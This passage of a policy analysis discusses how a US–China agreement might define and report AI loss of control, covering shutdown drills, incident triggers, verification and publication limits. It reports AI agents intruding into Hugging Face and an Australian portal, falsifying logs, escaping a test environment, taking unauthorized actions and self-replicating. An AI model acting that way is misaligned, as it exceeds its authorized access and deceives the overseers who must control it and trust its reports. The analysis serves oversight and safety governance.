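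For the shutdown duty, the Venice statement recommends automatic checks that stop a model when someone uses it outside the conditions its developer assumed. A drill would test whether staff could stop an agent running in several data centers, cancel its passwords and find every program it had started. The time they took would give negotiators a figure for "promptly", which the definition of loss of control leaves undefined.

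A government could also use a fast shutdown system for political ends, such as ordering a company to switch off a popular chatbot during a protest. The Chinese government can do this without a treaty, but other governments might cite one to justify acquiring the power. The company should therefore operate the system, and the agreement should list the events that require a shutdown.

### What should trigger an incident report

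Washington and Beijing have agreed on a channel for incidents, but a government can only pass on what its companies tell it. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, shows what a company's duty to report might look like. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Loss of control counts as such an incident if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The deadline is 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The analysis defines a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

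Specialists who spoke to VOA about the American–Chinese channel suggested different triggers. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The table applies these ideas and California's injury rule to events from 2026.

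| Event | Access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm | Injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | Yes | Debatable | None reported |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian government portal | No, because it is a third country | Debatable | None reported |
| Kimi K3 bypasses a closed test environment in Britain | No | No | No |
| Agents take 19 unauthorized actions in British tests | No | No | No |

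California's injury rule is too narrow for this purpose because it would exclude both real intrusions. SB 53 has a separate trigger for models that deceive their developers to get around controls, which might cover the falsified logs in the Hugging Face case. Chan's threshold would keep the number of notices small, but a system that copies itself may not yet have harmed anyone when a warning would help most. Triolo's threshold would apply earlier, but it would need to exclude trivial cases, such as an agent ignoring a website's terms of use, and it would not cover the intrusion in Australia.

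A better rule would separate the company's duty from the government's. A company would report to its own government whenever its system got past a security barrier on a computer it was not authorized to enter, copied its weights to such a computer, or kept running after an order to stop. The government would warn the other country's government if the affected computer was there or if the company could not say where the system had gone. In the Australian case, the United States would have to warn Australia, but would need to notify China only if the agent might have spread.

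Failures inside a sealed test would go into a periodic summary, because officials would stop reading urgent notices if they received one for every failure. In the Kimi case, a British laboratory ran the test and the Chinese developer may not have known about the failure, so testers should be required to tell the developer what they find.

Responsibility for reporting incidents is also unclear for open-weight models. Bessent said in November that each country would notify the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. If an American company built an agent on a Chinese open-weight model and lost control of it, each government could say that the model belonged to the other. The company operating the system should report the incident, because it has the logs and can try to stop the agent.

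### Who receives a report, how fast, and what it leaves out

Triolo suggested that dedicated technical staff handle the notices, either in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. In China, giving the job to the Cyberspace Administration alone would be a mistake. Companies already answer to it for political content, and a single form could soon cover both political content and safety incidents. A separate technical office would make it easier to keep chatbots' political answers out of the incident records.

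California's 15-day reporting deadline is far too long for a system that replicates. If every copy made one more copy each day, one system would become 32,768 after 15 days. A shortage of available computers would probably slow it down before then, but the first notice should still arrive within hours, even if it contains mistakes. A fuller account could follow within the 15 days. The company should not face a penalty for correcting its first notice, or its lawyers will delay sending it.

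The first notice could be short. It would identify the company and the affected computers, state whether the AI system had stopped, and list signs by which others could recognize it. It would not need to include the weights, the training methods or the customer's name. The security hole is harder to handle, because the owner of the affected computers needs a description of it but a rival's hackers could use one. The company could give the details to the owner and only a general description to the other government until the hole is fixed.

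Sometimes a government will also have to show that an intrusion was an accident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who sees no clear way for Beijing or Washington to assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. Logs would be the obvious evidence, but the agents that entered Hugging Face falsified logs, so companies would have to keep a copy of their logs that agents cannot alter.

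The duty comes closest to surveillance in those logs, because an agent that answers a customer's email also records the customer's correspondence. To detect loss of control, though, a company mostly needs to know which computers the agent contacted, which permissions it used and which programs it started. An agreement could require companies to keep that information and quickly delete the text of the correspondence. If police suspected that a customer had deliberately caused an incident, they could request the customer's identity through ordinary legal channels, with whatever protections those provide, and keep it out of the incident system.

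A government also needs ways to learn about incidents that companies hide. California accepts reports of critical incidents from the public as well as from developers, and it protects some whistleblowers. A hospital that found a strange AI agent on its network could report it even if the developer did not. Firms that test models for developers get no whistleblower protection, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. LawAI also doubts that the public will be able to see the companies' reports. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the law allows California to share the reports with the federal government but does not require it to. Washington would therefore need a national rule before it could make Beijing any promise that depends on them.

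Good reports will not help if nobody answers them. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They also quote Manoj Harjani, an AI governance researcher in Singapore, who questions whether the two governments would use the new alert system effectively. Lim and Kok note that the plans do not yet involve private companies, which would usually be the first to know if something went wrong.

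### Which safety research rivals can share

Companies could carry out these duties better if specialists in both countries worked on the methods together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined four risks of doing so:

- Safety research may make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- It may help a rival catch up or pull ahead.
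- It may expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid.
- It may give a rival the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They applied these risks to four areas of research and judged two of them, verification and protocols, easier to share. Protocols are agreed procedures and standards, which mostly record what everybody already knows. Shared infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster, is riskier because people can use it for almost anything. Evaluations are also riskier because testers try to draw out a model's best performance, and the techniques they discover can improve the model. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" was useful for testing and later went into the standing instructions of some commercial models.

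These are specialists' judgments, and Bucknall and colleagues don't claim that governments should avoid the two harder areas. Their classification is still encouraging for an agreement on loss of control. They put common definitions of an AI incident and standards for protecting weights under protocols, so two of the duties in the table fall in the easier group. Tests for self-replication fall in the harder group, although the two governments could share a reporting format and keep their best techniques private.

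All four risks concern rivalry between states, and none concerns what a government might do to its own citizens. So Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could safely work together on testing whether models produce false or biased content, because such tests reveal no military secrets. But that would be one of the worst places for a narrow agreement to start, since Washington and Beijing disagree about which statements about Taiwan are false. Joint tests for loss of control may reveal valuable techniques, but they don't require the two governments to agree about politics.

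### Verification and secrecy

Verifying compliance with these duties means confirming a particular claim, which is a smaller task than finding out everything about a system. In an example from Bucknall and colleagues, an inspector needs only a yes or no to learn whether a company trained its model on a certain declared dataset, whereas asking what data the company used would be asking for its secrets.

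Cryptography can help answer narrow questions. A company could compute a fingerprint of its model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal the contents. After a test, it could compute the fingerprint again under observation to show that it is running the model that passed. Dong argues that modern cryptographic methods can also prove to outsiders that an event took place without revealing weights or data, and that rivals should build such tools before they trust each other.

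This is right about the order, but the tools are less ready than it may suggest. Dong points out that mathematical proof can sometimes show whether code written by a model does what it should. Proving things about the model itself is much harder, and Bucknall and colleagues call current methods inadequate for language models and complex agents. A fingerprint also can't show that a company has no second, undeclared model in another building. To rule that out, inspectors would have to account for the company's chips and what they were doing. The methods for this, which Bucknall and colleagues describe as nascent, would have to withstand deliberate tampering.

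Inspectors who enter a data center to count chips may also learn how its security works and where it is weak, and the building may hold military projects or trade secrets worth billions of dollars. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that many arms agreements fail because inspection thorough enough to catch cheating can also reveal enough to help an attacker. This problem does not come from disagreement over political content, so it would remain even if China abolished censorship.

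The Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly over one another's territory to observe military forces, offers a partial solution. Members could use only certified cameras and sensors of an agreed resolution, so they could see tanks but not every detail. An AI equivalent might be a device that measures how much computing a data center did without recording what it computed. The United States and China would have to build it together, or each would suspect a backdoor. Bucknall and colleagues recommend developing it in the open and paying people who find flaws.

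Companies also guard their systems from one another. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models once in 2025 and nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models in 2026. If two companies in the same city can't easily agree on this, a Chinese inspection of either one is unlikely to happen soon.

The current incident channel avoids the problem because it involves no verification. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting what either side can build. A first agreement could go somewhat further by requiring steps that are easy to check, such as a shutdown drill that foreign observers watch on a company's test system. Promises that are harder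 to check, including limits on internal use, would depend on each government inspecting its own companies.

### Limits on publishing AI research

Some proposals for preventing loss of control would directly restrict the speech of researchers, though not of users. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

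A serious argument for the second ban is that a limit on computing power weakens whenever somebody publishes a more efficient training method. If a new algorithm lets people train a dangerous model with a hundredth of the chips, inspectors who count chips will miss it.

But a paper on training methods is mathematics and engineering, and American courts are suspicious of orders that stop people from publishing. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. A ban on algorithms would be harder to defend, since most of them have ordinary uses. To enforce it, governments would have to monitor what scientists write to one another. Chinese specialists might object as well, since Cai's conditions for cooperation included protecting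 scientific exchange.

A ban could also hide safety research. Engineers elsewhere need to know how an agent escaped a test environment to fix their own. A narrow agreement could avoid most of these problems by regulating what companies run but not what researchers write. It could still delay publication of a specific security hole until somebody repairs it, as software companies already ask researchers to do. A narrow agreement would not solve the problem of efficient algorithms, so people who think superintelligence is close will find it too weak.

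### Unwelcome answers as "loss of control"

A government could bring political content back into the agreement by defining "loss of control" broadly. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi's July 2026 call for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for monitoring and early warning to "prevent abuses and malicious use". An American official would probably take "loss of control" to mean runaway agents, but TC260 has also used the phrase for leaked weapons knowledge, so it can cover the information a model provides as well as its actions.

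The definition of loss of control also has a weak point, because it depends on a system's "authorized scope". Chinese regulators help set that scope, which includes the party line. In 2017 Tencent withdrew two chatbots from its messaging service after one of them answered "no" when a user asked whether it loved the Communist Party. That chatbot had exceeded its authorized scope, and it fell outside the definition only because Tencent could switch it off. When Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to discuss censored subjects and published the result, DeepSeek could not stop or reverse that, so a determined official could call it loss of control.

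Drafters could close this gap by defining the hazard by its effects on computers. A system would be out of control if it entered a computer without permission, copied itself to one, disabled its monitoring or kept running after an order to stop. Words shown to a member of the public would not count by themselves. If a model persuaded an employee to reveal a password and then used it, the unauthorized entry would count, whatever the model had said. Drafters would need a separate provision, which they could take from the Beijing statement, to cover a model's false statements to its own engineers about its abilities.

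Western governments would have to accept the same limit. They could not report a Chinese model's propaganda as a loss-of-control incident, even if it reached millions of people. If Beijing used the channel to complain about an American chatbot's answers on Taiwan, officials in Washington could ask for evidence that the chatbot had broken into a computer or ignored an order to stop.
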